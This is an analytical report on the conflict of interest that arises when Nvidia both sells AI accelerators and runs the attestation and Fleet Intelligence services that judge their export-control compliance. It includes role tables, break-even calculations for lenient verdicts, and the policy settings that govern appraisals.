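# Conflict of interest when a chipmaker sells AI accelerators and judges their compliance

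## Who signs, who judges and who relies when an AI chip reports on itself

AI accelerators are processors for training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia is their leading designer. US export rules limit where the most capable accelerators may go and who may use them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces these rules. One of its concerns is diversion, which means moving a controlled chip to a place or user that its export terms forbid.

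In remote attestation, an AI chip sends signed statements about its own identity and state to a remote party that checks them. The manufacturer has to take part because it puts the signing key into the chip and knows what the approved firmware looks like. It may also run the service that checks the statements and returns a pass or a fail. If a regulator relies on that result, the manufacturer is judging the compliance of customers who pay it.

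A person or organisation has a conflict of interest when a secondary interest could sway a judgement that others rely on, whether or not it does. Here the judgement is the verdict on a chip or a customer, and the secondary interest is the chipmaker's revenue. A referee whose sister plays for one of the teams has a conflict of interest even if she referees the match perfectly. Showing that a conflict exists doesn't require proof of misconduct, but it does require an account of who performs each step.

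### The roles in remote attestation

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives each step a name. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published it as an informational document that offers a shared vocabulary and is not binding.

The device, called the attester, produces evidence, which is a set of claims about its own condition. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the device can be trusted to measure itself and sign the results. A reference value provider, typically also the manufacturer, publishes the measurements that approved firmware and software should produce. The verifier compares the evidence with the endorsements and reference values under an appraisal policy, then signs a result. The relying party acts on that result. The verifier's owner writes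 the appraisal policy, and the relying party's owner writes a separate policy for using the results.

In every case, the verifier judges the device, and then the relying party judges whether the verifier's answer is good enough for its purpose. Even a regulator that accepts every pass without question is applying the simplest possible policy.

Birkholz and colleagues note that this design is convenient for the relying party. Because the verifier signs its results, the relying party needs a trust relationship only with the verifier, rather than with each manufacturer and device. This is a drawback when the verifier has a conflict of interest, because the relying party receives one signed result in place of everything it might have examined. The architecture also lets a single organisation hold any combination of roles, so an endorser may verify its own products.

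### One request, from nonce to signed result

Nvidia, for example, fuses a private signing key into the silicon of each Blackwell GPU (the generation after Hopper) during manufacture. It says the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host machine. A device certificate, which is an endorsement in the vocabulary above, ties the matching public key to a genuine Nvidia GPU.

A request begins with a nonce, a random value used only once. In Nvidia's *Attest GPU V3*, the reference page for one version of the request, the nonce is a string of 64 hexadecimal characters. The GPU signs the nonce together with its measurements, so nobody can pass off an old response as a new one. Birkholz and colleagues point out that although the signature must be newer than the nonce, the measurements it covers may be older, for instance if the device recorded them when it started up.

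Software on the customer's machine then collects the evidence. According to a user's question on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the request on Hopper GPUs goes to the GPU's driver, which passes it to a processor on the GPU, and that processor supplies signed measurements. Nvidia says these cover, among other things, hardware configuration, firmware, the state of the hardware at start-up, runtime state and the microcode that the driver loads.

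The customer's software sends the nonce, the GPU's architecture, the evidence and the certificate to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). NRAS uses two other Nvidia services, both defined in Nvidia's licence terms for this software. The Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service publishes the known-good states of Nvidia firmware and drivers. The certificate status service reports whether an Nvidia-issued certificate is valid, revoked or unknown. According to Nvidia's *Attestation Suite Architecture Overview*, it also covers the certificates for the manifests' reference values, so Nvidia can withdraw a manifest as well as publish one.

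NRAS checks, in a fixed order, whether the certificate leads back to Nvidia and is still valid, whether the report's signature matches the certificate, and whether the measurements match the manifest. It then signs the result and returns it as a bundle, which Nvidia describes as one overall token for the request plus a separate token for each device. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the overall token repeats the nonce and gives the overall result in a single true-or-false field.

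The relying party can write its own policy for evaluating the detailed claims. According to Nvidia's documentation for its attestation software, the result depends on the overall field if there is no such policy. A relying party that keeps the default settings therefore accepts Nvidia's judgement.

### The roles that Nvidia fills

| Role | Task | Who does it for an Nvidia GPU | Does Nvidia fill it? |
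| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attester | Produces signed evidence | The GPU, in the customer's hands | No, but Nvidia designs it |
| Endorser | Vouches for the device and its key | Nvidia, with device certificates | Yes |
| Reference value provider | Publishes approved measurements | Nvidia, with the RIM service | Yes |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence | NRAS, or whoever runs the local verifier | Yes, with NRAS |
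| Verifier owner | Writes the policy for appraising evidence | Nvidia for NRAS, or the local verifier's operator | Yes, with NRAS |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The customer, the customer's tenants, possibly a regulator | Yes, in its fleet-monitoring service |
| Relying party owner | Writes the policy for using results | Whoever runs the relying party | Yes, in its fleet-monitoring service |

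The local verifier, the main alternative to NRAS, is Nvidia software that performs the comparison on a machine the customer chooses. The workflow in Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* still uses the RIM service and the certificate status service. An operator can keep copies of the data from these services with Trust Outpost, another Nvidia product, but the data still comes from Nvidia. Nvidia also steers users towards NRAS by titling the page for the remote route *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*.

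A verdict on an Nvidia GPU can come from Nvidia even when another company issues it. Intel sells a verification service, Intel Trust Authority, which checks evidence from Intel's own processors. According to Intel, when a customer asks it to cover an Nvidia GPU as well, the service forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia's attestation service, NRAS, and embeds Nvidia's signed answer in its own token. If NRAS is down, Intel's service returns an error and no token. Anyone who relies on the token therefore has only Nvidia's opinion of the GPU, without a second, independent one from Intel.

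Some of this concentration is hard to avoid. Nvidia builds the firmware, so it is the natural source of reference measurements for approved firmware, and the IETF document treats manufacturers as the usual endorsers. An IETF working-group wiki lists Nvidia's RIM service, which anyone can query, as a source of both reference values and endorsements. The verifier's job is easier to separate, because a regulator, a laboratory or a rival company could write the policy and run the comparison, depending on Nvidia only for the inputs.

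As a safeguard, Nvidia runs NRAS in a secure enclave, a protected environment that itself undergoes attestation. This makes it harder for an intruder to tamper with an appraisal. It does little about the conflict of interest, because Nvidia itself might choose lenient rules, and the enclave would apply them as written.

### A genuine chip and a compliant chip

The verdict discussed so far is a technical verdict on whether the chip is genuine and has approved firmware. An export regulator needs a compliance verdict on whether the chip's location and use are allowed by its licence.

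Birkholz and colleagues make nearly the same distinction with an office example. A company that checks laptops before letting them onto its network may want to admit only the healthy laptops it owns, rather than every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer. An endorsement helps to authenticate a laptop but doesn't determine whether the company should admit it. Birkholz and colleagues warn against basing authorisation in such cases solely on a policy that treats all of a manufacturer's devices alike.

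The same goes for a smuggled GPU. If nobody has touched its firmware, it is a genuine chip in a known-good state, and it should pass a technical appraisal in Shanghai just as it would in Texas. That pass would be correct, and would become a false pass (a favourable verdict on a chip that does not comply) only if someone read it as a compliance verdict.

Whoever judges compliance also needs facts that firmware measurements don't contain, namely the terms of that chip's licence, evidence of where the chip is, and the identity of its user. The user can be hard to identify because cloud companies rent out accelerators over the internet. A GPU can stay at a permitted site in Malaysia while a prohibited customer uses it from another country.

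The chipmaker's interests also differ between the technical and compliance verdicts. A counterfeit or tampered GPU hurts both Nvidia and the honest customer, so a strict technical verdict mostly suits both. A paying customer may fail because of stale firmware, but an update fixes that. A finding that a customer has diverted its GPUs, however, could end that customer's orders. The conflict of interest is therefore much stronger for compliance verdicts, which also leave more room for judgement.

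NRAS currently gives the technical verdict to whoever submits the evidence. That may be the GPU's owner, a tenant who wants assurance before loading confidential data, or another service acting for them. Nvidia also makes compliance judgements, but it does so by sending people to customers' sites after shipment. It says these visits are meant to ensure "that products remain where they are permitted to be." Its fleet-monitoring service falls somewhere between these two kinds of judgement.

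### Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence is a cloud service that monitors a customer's GPUs through a small program, or agent, on each host machine. Nvidia dates its introduction to 2025, but the service was still in development when the company described it that December. Nvidia said the service would be opt-in and would show operators the power use, temperature, errors and configuration of their GPUs. It also said that the agent would read telemetry and change nothing, and that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

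Reuters reported a further use that month, in a story The Standard ran as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. An Nvidia official said the software would estimate a chip's location from the time delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as precisely as other internet services can. Sources told Reuters that it could indicate which country the chip was in. Nvidia would offer it first on Blackwell GPUs, which have more security features for attestation than earlier generations.

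A signal in optical fibre covers roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server sends a challenge and the reply arrives *t* milliseconds later, the signal has travelled there and back, so the chip can be at most about 100 × *t* kilometres away. A reply after 5 milliseconds puts it within 500 kilometres. Cable detours, busy routers and processing time all add delay, so the true distance is usually well below the limit. Each server's limit draws a circle around that server, and with servers in several cities, the chip must lie where the circles overlap.

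A fast reply can show that a chip is near a server, but a slow one can't show that it is far away, because network congestion delays a reply much as distance does. So the location of the servers matters, and somebody has to decide how much delay to allow. The method also needs attestation, in which the GPU signs the reply with its own key. Otherwise, any computer near the server could answer for a GPU that is somewhere else.

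Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites, through another outlet, an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that locating a chip by signal timing is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A signal in optical fibre travels 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond. That accuracy would usually be enough to tell which country a chip is in, but it would be hard to distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across a narrow strait. The method also can't show who is using a chip, so even a perfect location check would answer only part of the compliance question.

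Nvidia announced the general release in a blog post that *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) dates to May 2026. According to the post, the agent collects signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to NRAS. NRAS compares them with the reference manifests and sends a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence, which displays it to the customer. The check runs daily or on demand. Because Nvidia's verifier reports to another Nvidia service before the customer sees the result, the table above shows Nvidia filling the relying party's role too.

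The agent's code is open source, so an outsider can inspect what leaves the customer's machine, but can learn little from it about the code on Nvidia's side, where the appraisal happens. The service monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. A location estimate for a Hopper GPU would therefore presumably rest on software running on a machine that the customer controls.

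That post is about inventory, health and integrity, and does not mention signal delay. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* does not describe a location verdict either. In that version, newly enrolled machines appear as "Unassigned", and the customer sorts them into "compute zones", which are groups for data centres, states or countries. A zone therefore records where the customer says a machine is. The customer can download the inventory as a CSV file, which is plain text that anyone can edit, and can choose how long the service keeps its data (365 days by default). This is all reasonable for a tool that helps operators run their own data centres, but an auditor would want to know which entries the service measured and which the customer typed in.

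### From optional tool to audit record

The tool's purpose shifted in November 2026. On 6 November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers in Southeast Asia would have to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia went further and said that, as part of a wider compliance programme, it would require the tool for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators) outside the United States. The tool's stated function is to let customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits."

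Nvidia put coverage at more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and growing. It gave no total for GPUs in the field, so the share covered is unknown. In its blog post on the general release, Nvidia mentions hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud operation alone.

The records may soon have commercial value for customers. Martin reports that BIS issued rules in November requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped get its customers approved. If BIS starts to count enrolment in an applicant's favour, a pass will be worth money to both the customer and the company that sells it more GPUs.

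Nvidia's announcement leaves open who decides whether a GPU's location complies. Under its wording, the customer verifies and BIS audits. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a similar account, in which the tool's records feed the agency's audits. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) instead describes the system as a way for regulators and Nvidia to check whether chips are at authorised locations. The conflict of interest enters at a different point in each arrangement.

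Nvidia might compare each estimated location with the licence and give BIS a list of passes and fails. Nvidia would then be the verifier for compliance in the full sense, and BIS would be relying on the judgement of the customer's supplier. Or Nvidia might only estimate the locations, which the customer would present to BIS for comparison with the licence. BIS would then make the decision, but Nvidia would still choose how to turn delays into a position and what to do with a GPU that stopped answering. BIS could also ask for the signed replies and raw timings and appraise them itself. Nvidia would then be just the endorser and source of reference values, much as it is for anyone who runs the local verifier.

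The announcement does not give a start date, the GPU generations covered, or the consequences for a neocloud that refuses. As Voltgrid News notes, it also leaves unclear whether BIS will see the data outside an audit. Nor does it specify what a record contains, which matters most to anyone deciding whether to accept these verdicts, because a second verifier can appraise a signed reply with its timing but not a bare "pass".

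## Calculating what a lenient verdict is worth to the chipmaker

Nvidia can lose a customer by judging it noncompliant, and can get into trouble by clearing one that has diverted its chips. Anyone who relies on Nvidia's verdicts can compare these two risks using a short formula and the company's published accounts. The result measures only how strong the temptation to be lenient is, and a chipmaker may well resist it.

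### The break-even chance of discovery

Suppose a chipmaker finds signs that a customer has diverted some of its accelerators, and must choose between a fail and a false pass. Four quantities matter:

- *R* is the value of the future orders that depend on the verdict, meaning those the customer will place after a pass but not after a fail.
- *m* is the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making and delivering the product.
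- *p* is the chance that someone discovers the false pass and holds the chipmaker responsible for it.
- *L* is everything the chipmaker then loses, including fines, export licences and other customers' orders.

A false pass is profitable for the chipmaker when *m* × *R* > *p* × *L*. This means the chance of discovery, *p*, must be below the break-even value of *m* × *R* / *L*.

At a 70% gross margin, the chipmaker has $700 million of profit at stake in a hypothetical customer's $1 billion of future orders. If discovery of a false pass would cost it $300 million, the false pass is profitable even when discovery is certain, so more inspections alone would not deter the chipmaker. If discovery would cost $2 billion, a false pass is unprofitable once the chance of discovery exceeds 35%.

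*p* is smaller than the chance that the diversion is discovered. Customers can fool an honest verifier, so a lenient one can often claim that it was fooled too. If half of all diversions were discovered, and investigators traced half of those to a lenient appraisal, *p* would be 25%, which is too low for even the $2 billion loss to deter the chipmaker.

Violations can also take years to discover. In 2024, Commerce Department investigators began examining Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of routing Nvidia chips to China. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), no charges or court filings were public by 1 December 2026. A loss that distant matters less than an order this quarter, especially to a sales manager who may have changed jobs by then.

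### The example with Nvidia's own margin

In its latest results, for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8%. At that margin, the invented customer's orders would be worth $748 million in profit. A $300 million loss still wouldn't deter a lenient verdict, even if discovery were certain, and a $2 billion loss would deter one only if the chance of discovery exceeded 37.4%. Nvidia expects a margin of 71% to 72% next quarter, which would lower that threshold only slightly, to about 36%.

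Gross margin is a better guide here than operating margin, which was about 67% in the same quarter, because Nvidia's research and administrative costs would not fall if one customer stopped buying. But the 74.8% gross margin is an average over everything Nvidia sells, and the margin on a particular order may differ.

Accounting for taxes and early discovery makes leniency a little less attractive. Nvidia paid tax at an effective rate of 16.5% in the first half of its fiscal year, and companies generally can't deduct fines from taxable income. If the whole $2 billion were a fine, the threshold would fall to about 31%. The chipmaker may also get caught before it has delivered all the orders. If it were always caught halfway through delivery, the threshold before tax would be about 32%.

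### Scarce chips and weak demand

The profit at stake depends much more on how easily the chipmaker can sell the refused chips to other buyers. Let *s* be the share of the refused orders that it can't replace. The profit at stake is then *m* × *R* × *s*. If other buyers would take nine-tenths of the chips at the same price, *s* is 0.1 and the $748 million falls to about $75 million.

A customer's refusal can also cost the chipmaker more than its margin. If the chipmaker has already paid to make the chips and nobody else wants them, it loses the full $1 billion of revenue.

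| Invented customer with $1 billion of future orders | At stake | Chance of discovery needed to deter, if the loss is $300 million | Chance needed, if the loss is $2 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% margin, no other buyers | $700 million | Never deters | 35% |
| 74.8% margin, no other buyers | $748 million | Never deters | 37.4% |
| 74.8% margin, other buyers take nine-tenths | $75 million | 25% | 3.7% |
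| Chips already made, no other buyers | $1 billion | Never deters | 50% |

Most recent evidence suggests that accelerators are scarce. In November 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "cloud GPUs are sold out" (Nvidia, 2025). That describes capacity for rent more than chips for sale, but Nvidia also reported "certain supply constraints" on its current systems in its quarterly filing of August 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). In November 2026 it raised its forecast of revenue growth in fiscal 2028 from 70% to roughly 75%, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). While chips remain scarce, Nvidia loses little by being strict with most customers.

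The same boom would make weak demand more costly for Nvidia. To secure parts and factory capacity, the company raised its commitments to suppliers from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July. They reached $390 billion in October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of these agreements, but if demand fell, it would have to pay for much of that supply while looking for buyers. A customer with cash would then become valuable, even if its compliance was doubtful.

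Chips designed for a single market can lack other buyers even in a boom. Nvidia designed its H20 accelerator for China to comply with earlier US export limits. When the United States began requiring a licence to export it in 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase obligations. Someone who relies on Nvidia's verdicts should therefore ask about demand for the particular product, since company-wide figures can hide a glut.

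### Past sales and unpaid bills

Only future orders belong in *R*. Nvidia has already earned its profit on a customer's past purchases, and a failing verdict does not take that away. A company that has bought $5 billion of GPUs and plans to buy no more gives Nvidia less reason to be lenient than one that has bought nothing but has a large order pending. A list of Nvidia's biggest past customers is therefore a poor guide to where leniency is most likely.

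Past sales can also give a chipmaker a reason to be lenient, because the customer may not have paid yet. At the end of July 2026, customers owed Nvidia $63 billion, roughly 60 days of sales, and five direct customers owed 70% of it. Payment is usually due shortly after delivery, but Nvidia gives some customers with strong credit ratings up to a year. A failing verdict may also prompt investigators to ask how carefully Nvidia vetted the original sale, and a chipmaker might want to avoid that question even if the customer will never order again.

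### How much depends on one customer

Nvidia's real customers can be far larger than the hypothetical one. In the quarter to 26 July 2026, one direct customer accounted for 16% of revenue, or about $15.4 billion. At the quarter's 75% margin, that is about $11.5 billion of gross profit. If a quarter's orders from that customer depended on a verdict, a $2 billion loss would not deter leniency. With a 35% chance of discovery, the loss would have to exceed $33 billion to outweigh that profit.

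In the first half of the fiscal year, three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue. For all of fiscal 2026, one accounted for 22%, according to Nvidia's *Segment Information*.

Nvidia's direct customers are often server makers or distributors that sell to somebody else, so the neocloud that a regulator worries about may be an indirect customer. Nvidia reports revenue by the location of the direct customer's headquarters: 62% from the United States, 28% from Taiwan, 8% from China including Hong Kong, and 1% from everywhere else. If a Malaysian neocloud buys servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer, Nvidia therefore counts the chip sale as Taiwanese revenue. The Chinese share, nearly $7.9 billion, likewise doesn't show how many chips went to China, or which kinds.

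So an outsider can't work out *R* for a particular neocloud from Nvidia's filings. Nvidia can estimate it, because it already estimates revenue from indirect customers using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. It reports that some of these customers each account for 10% or more of its revenue. A regulator could ask Nvidia for these estimates and the customer's pending orders before accepting a verdict.

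In the quarter to October 2026, hyperscale customers, which are mainly the largest cloud and internet companies, accounted for $60.1 billion, or 52%, of Nvidia's revenue. Another $47.5 billion, or 41%, came from a category that combines AI clouds with industrial firms and other enterprises. Neoclouds fall mostly in this category, but Nvidia doesn't publish their share of it. The category's revenue grew by 195% in a year, so its future orders may be worth much more than its past ones.

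### Shares, guarantees and unsold capacity

A chipmaker that owns part of its customer has more at stake than the next order. Suppose Nvidia held a $500 million stake in the invented customer, and a finding of diversion would halve the value of those shares. The amount at stake would rise from $748 million to $998 million, and a potential $2 billion loss would deter leniency only if the chance of discovery exceeded about 50%. The incentive to protect the shares remains even when chips are scarce, because selling the chips to someone else would not prevent the shares from losing value.

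At the end of July 2026, Nvidia held $99 billion of equity investments, nearly a third of its total assets, and had committed a further $25 billion. Gains on shares made up about a sixth of its pre-tax income in the first half of the fiscal year. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*, reports that Nvidia's purchases of other companies' stock rose nearly twelvefold in a year. Nvidia says the investments focus on leading AI laboratories, companies that finance infrastructure, and other private companies, not all of which buy its chips. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed", since a fall in AI spending would hurt both its chip sales and its investments. A failing compliance verdict could also hurt both, on a smaller scale.

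Nvidia also guarantees up to $3.5 billion of data-centre lease payments for certain AI cloud companies, which have put $712 million in escrow to reduce its risk. If a finding of diversion pushed one of them into default, Nvidia would have to pay part of that company's rent. Another guarantee, capped at $105 billion, supports OpenAI's leases at a site in Ohio. It gives Nvidia a large interest in OpenAI's financial health but adds little to the temptation to overlook diversion abroad. Osmonbekov puts Nvidia's total credit guarantees at $118 billion by November.

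Nvidia's newer agreements with AI clouds create a more direct conflict. A cloud company buys Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia promises to buy any committed capacity the company can't rent to others. Nvidia also gets a share of the rental revenue if certain conditions are met. Its outstanding commitments were $36 billion in July 2026, and Osmonbekov reports $32 billion for the following quarter.

Suppose one of these companies rents GPUs to a tenant that export rules prohibit. If Nvidia reports the tenant, the capacity becomes vacant and Nvidia may have to pay for it. If it doesn't report the tenant, it avoids that bill and may collect part of the rent. Nvidia doesn't name these partners or their locations in its filing, so it is unclear whether any of them are among the foreign neoclouds that must use Fleet Intelligence, though BIS could ask Nvidia.

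### Penalties under US export law

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can impose a civil penalty for each violation of up to about $374,000 (the 2025 figure, which rises with inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A criminal conviction can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also deny a company the right to export.

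The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the illegal transactions, so it can be smaller than the profit a lenient verdict protects if the customer diverts only a small part of what it buys. If all $1 billion of the hypothetical customer's future orders were illegal exports, the maximum would be $2 billion, more than the chipmaker's $748 million of profit on those orders. If only $50 million of its GPUs were diverted, the maximum would be $100 million, while the chipmaker would still be protecting the full $748 million.

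Liability also depends on what the chipmaker knew. BIS can impose civil penalties for many violations without proving knowledge, but a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation. A chipmaker that shipped legally to Malaysia isn't automatically responsible if the buyer later moves the chips. One of the main rules that could make it liable prohibits selling, servicing or otherwise dealing with an item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of a violation, and BIS can infer that awareness when a company consciously disregards or wilfully avoids the facts.

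This gives a chipmaker that assesses its own customers a reason to keep its checks weak. Once it finds a diversion, it has knowledge, so continuing service or shipping more becomes much riskier. If its checks are too weak to find anything, it is safer, unless BIS can show that it deliberately avoided the facts. Separate rules prohibit false or misleading statements to BIS. The chipmaker could break them by issuing a pass it knew to be wrong, but probably not by following generous published criteria.

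BIS treats voluntary disclosure of a violation as a reason to reduce the penalty. A chipmaker that may have made mistakes in the original sale therefore has less to lose by reporting honestly, although it would still lose the customer's orders.

Actual penalties have been small by Nvidia's standards. In 2023 BIS fined the hard drive maker Seagate $300 million for selling about $1.1 billion of drives to the Chinese company Huawei. BIS called it the largest standalone administrative penalty in its history. In 2025 Cadence, which makes chip-design software, pleaded guilty over sales to a Chinese military university and agreed to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC.

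BIS estimated that Seagate's $300 million penalty was more than twice its net profit on the sales. At Nvidia's current margin, $1.1 billion of sales would bring in more than $800 million of gross profit, so the same penalty would leave Nvidia with most of the gain. Nvidia earned $300 million of gross profit about every eight hours in its latest quarter, so fines the size of those in these cases would do little to deter it.

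### Market access and reputation

Losing access to a market would cost far more than any of these fines. In 2018 BIS barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker that had broken an earlier settlement, and within weeks ZTE said it had stopped its main operations. It regained access to American suppliers only after paying $1 billion and placing another $400 million in escrow.

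In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia made about $36 billion of sales to direct customers with headquarters outside the United States, earning about $27 billion of gross profit at its margin. If a ban on such sales cost Nvidia that much profit, a false pass worth $748 million would lose money on average once the chance of discovery exceeded about 3%. But the threat of a total ban is hard to believe, because much of this revenue comes through Taiwanese companies that build servers, including for American data centres, and a ban would hurt the United States as well. BIS could more credibly threaten to refuse licences for one country or for customers whose compliance Nvidia had vouched for. The November rules that require licences for Malaysia, Singapore and other countries give BIS more opportunity to refuse licences.

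How much reputation would add is uncertain. Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares fell 10% in early trading on 12 November 2026, when Huang resigned after an affair with a former Megaspeed executive raised those concerns. For a company worth trillions of dollars, that drop is far larger than any export fine. But investors were reacting to the loss of Nvidia's founder as well as to the security questions, and nobody had shown that Nvidia issued a false pass.

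Customers appear to have reacted much less. On the earnings call five days later, the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said customers, suppliers and partners were "100% behind us", according to Kerravala. That is the company's own account, but the higher growth forecast fits it. According to *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026), Huang's resignation lasted 11 days. He then faced questions from Congress about export controls. For now, Nvidia seems more likely to lose political goodwill than orders over a scandal.

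A chipmaker with a policy of leniency will pass many customers, and discovery of one case may lead investigators to the rest. Suppose there are ten customers like the invented one, and each has an independent 10% chance of exposing the policy. The chance that at least one exposes it is 65%. With $7.5 billion of profit at stake across all ten, the combined loss from exposure would have to exceed about $11.5 billion to deter the policy. For one customer alone, with $750 million of profit at stake, the loss would have to exceed about $7.5 billion.

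So leniency becomes more attractive when the chipmaker extends it to more customers, unless the loss grows too. The loss may grow if other customers leave, as in the economist Linda DeAngelo's theory of auditor independence, where an auditor with many clients has more to lose from favouring one. But Nvidia's customers have little reason to leave a lenient judge unless BIS stops accepting its passing verdicts.

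### Severity towards customers who buy rival chips

The chipmaker may also gain from being too strict. It competes with companies such as AMD, and some of its largest customers design their own accelerators. A harsh verdict, or the fear of one, could discourage a customer from buying elsewhere.

Suppose another customer plans to spend $500 million with Nvidia and $500 million with a rival. If it moves $200 million to Nvidia in the hope of easier treatment, Nvidia gains about $150 million of gross profit without failing anyone. If Nvidia carried out the implied threat and failed the customer, it would lose up to $374 million in profit when demand is weak, but only about $37 million if other buyers would take nine-tenths of the chips. Scarcity therefore reduces both the profit Nvidia would lose by being unfairly severe and its temptation to be lenient.

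There is no direct evidence that Nvidia would use compliance verdicts in this way. It does place a high value on exclusivity. In return for Nvidia's guarantee of up to $105 billion, the Ohio site will host only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions. This open commercial deal also shows that Nvidia has safer ways to reward loyalty than a dishonest verdict. In 2024 Jonathan Ross, then head of the rival chip designer Groq, told *The Wall Street Journal* that buyers feared slower deliveries if Nvidia learned they were dealing with competitors. A competitor's account of what buyers fear is weak evidence about what Nvidia does, but it suggests how a threat could work without anyone stating it.

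Wrongful failures should be easier to discover than wrongful passes, because only the failed customer has a reason to complain. Competition law also gives regulators a way to punish wrongful failures. But a customer that depends on Nvidia for its next shipment may hesitate to complain. And if Nvidia were lenient with loyal customers and severe with others, its overall pass rate could still look normal.

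### The government's share of chip revenue

The US government also has a financial interest. In August 2025 the Trump administration arranged to take 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales to China in return for export licences. For the more powerful H200, the government charges a 25% import tariff instead. The tariff applies when the chips enter the United States for inspection, which the licences require before the chips go on to China.

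The sums are small so far. In the quarter to July 2026, these shipments made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion of data-centre revenue, partly because the Chinese government restricted purchases. Even if the tariff applied to the full sale price, it would have raised less than about $225 million that quarter. In its forecast for the following winter, Nvidia assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China.

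Nvidia has been unable to pass the cost of the tariff on to its customers. If sales recovered, it could therefore lose up to $250 million of its profit on $1 billion of H200 orders, and the threshold with a $2 billion loss would fall from 37.4% to about 25%. The government would gain that $250 million, but only while it kept allowing the shipments, so a finding that a licensed Chinese buyer had broken its terms would cost both Nvidia and the Treasury money.

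With smuggled chips, however, the government has a financial interest in strict enforcement. It collects no tariff on a GPU that reaches China secretly through Malaysia, and that GPU may replace a sale on which it would have collected one. The tariff goes to the Treasury rather than to BIS's budget, so BIS officials don't gain directly, but they work for an administration that has chosen to earn money from the exports they license.

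## Finding the choices that can make an appraisal lenient

A chipmaker can pass a doubtful customer without forging anything. Every appraisal follows a policy, and someone has to decide how old the firmware may be, how long a chip may stay silent and how slow its replies may be. If these limits are generous enough, software that applies them correctly to genuine evidence will return a pass.

Nvidia documents some of these choices, including the name of the setting, but others have no public setting. The table lists them in the order they arise.

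| Choice | Documented claim or setting | Nvidia's default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which firmware versions pass | Version numbers; status of each version's manifest | Any version with a valid manifest |
| Missing or old evidence | Nonce match; error codes | Error and no verdict. No public setting for how long a GPU may stay silent |
| Manifest certificate on hold | Switch to allow holds | Not allowed |
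| Status service unreachable | Lifetime of saved answers; switch for the nonce check | Retry, then error |
| Tolerated signal delay or distance | No public setting | Unknown |
| Which anomalies reach a human at Nvidia | No public setting | Unknown |
| When Nvidia reports a customer | No public setting | Unknown |

### Old firmware

The verifier checks a GPU's measurements against the manifest for whatever firmware version the GPU reports. Nvidia's list of claims, the individual findings behind a result, includes one for whether the GPU's and manifest's versions match but none for whether a newer version exists. A GPU with two-year-old firmware can therefore pass until the manifest's certificate expires or Nvidia revokes it.

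Old manifests can stay online for a long time. In April 2025, the list on the IETF wiki still included a manifest for a 535-series driver, although Nvidia had since released the 550 series. The old driver may still have failed attestation, because Nvidia could have revoked the manifest's certificate and left the file online. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* gives the manifest status for each supported combination of firmware and driver, so an outsider who saved copies regularly could see when Nvidia stopped accepting a version. Nvidia's release notes (2025) also set minimum firmware versions, but only for running one software release in a protected mode, not for passing attestation.

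A relying party can set its own cut-off for firmware and driver versions, because the result includes them. It writes the rule in Rego, a policy language. The example policy in Nvidia's *Configuring attestation* has no cut-off. Nvidia describes it as checking only that every device is a GPU and that its measurements match.

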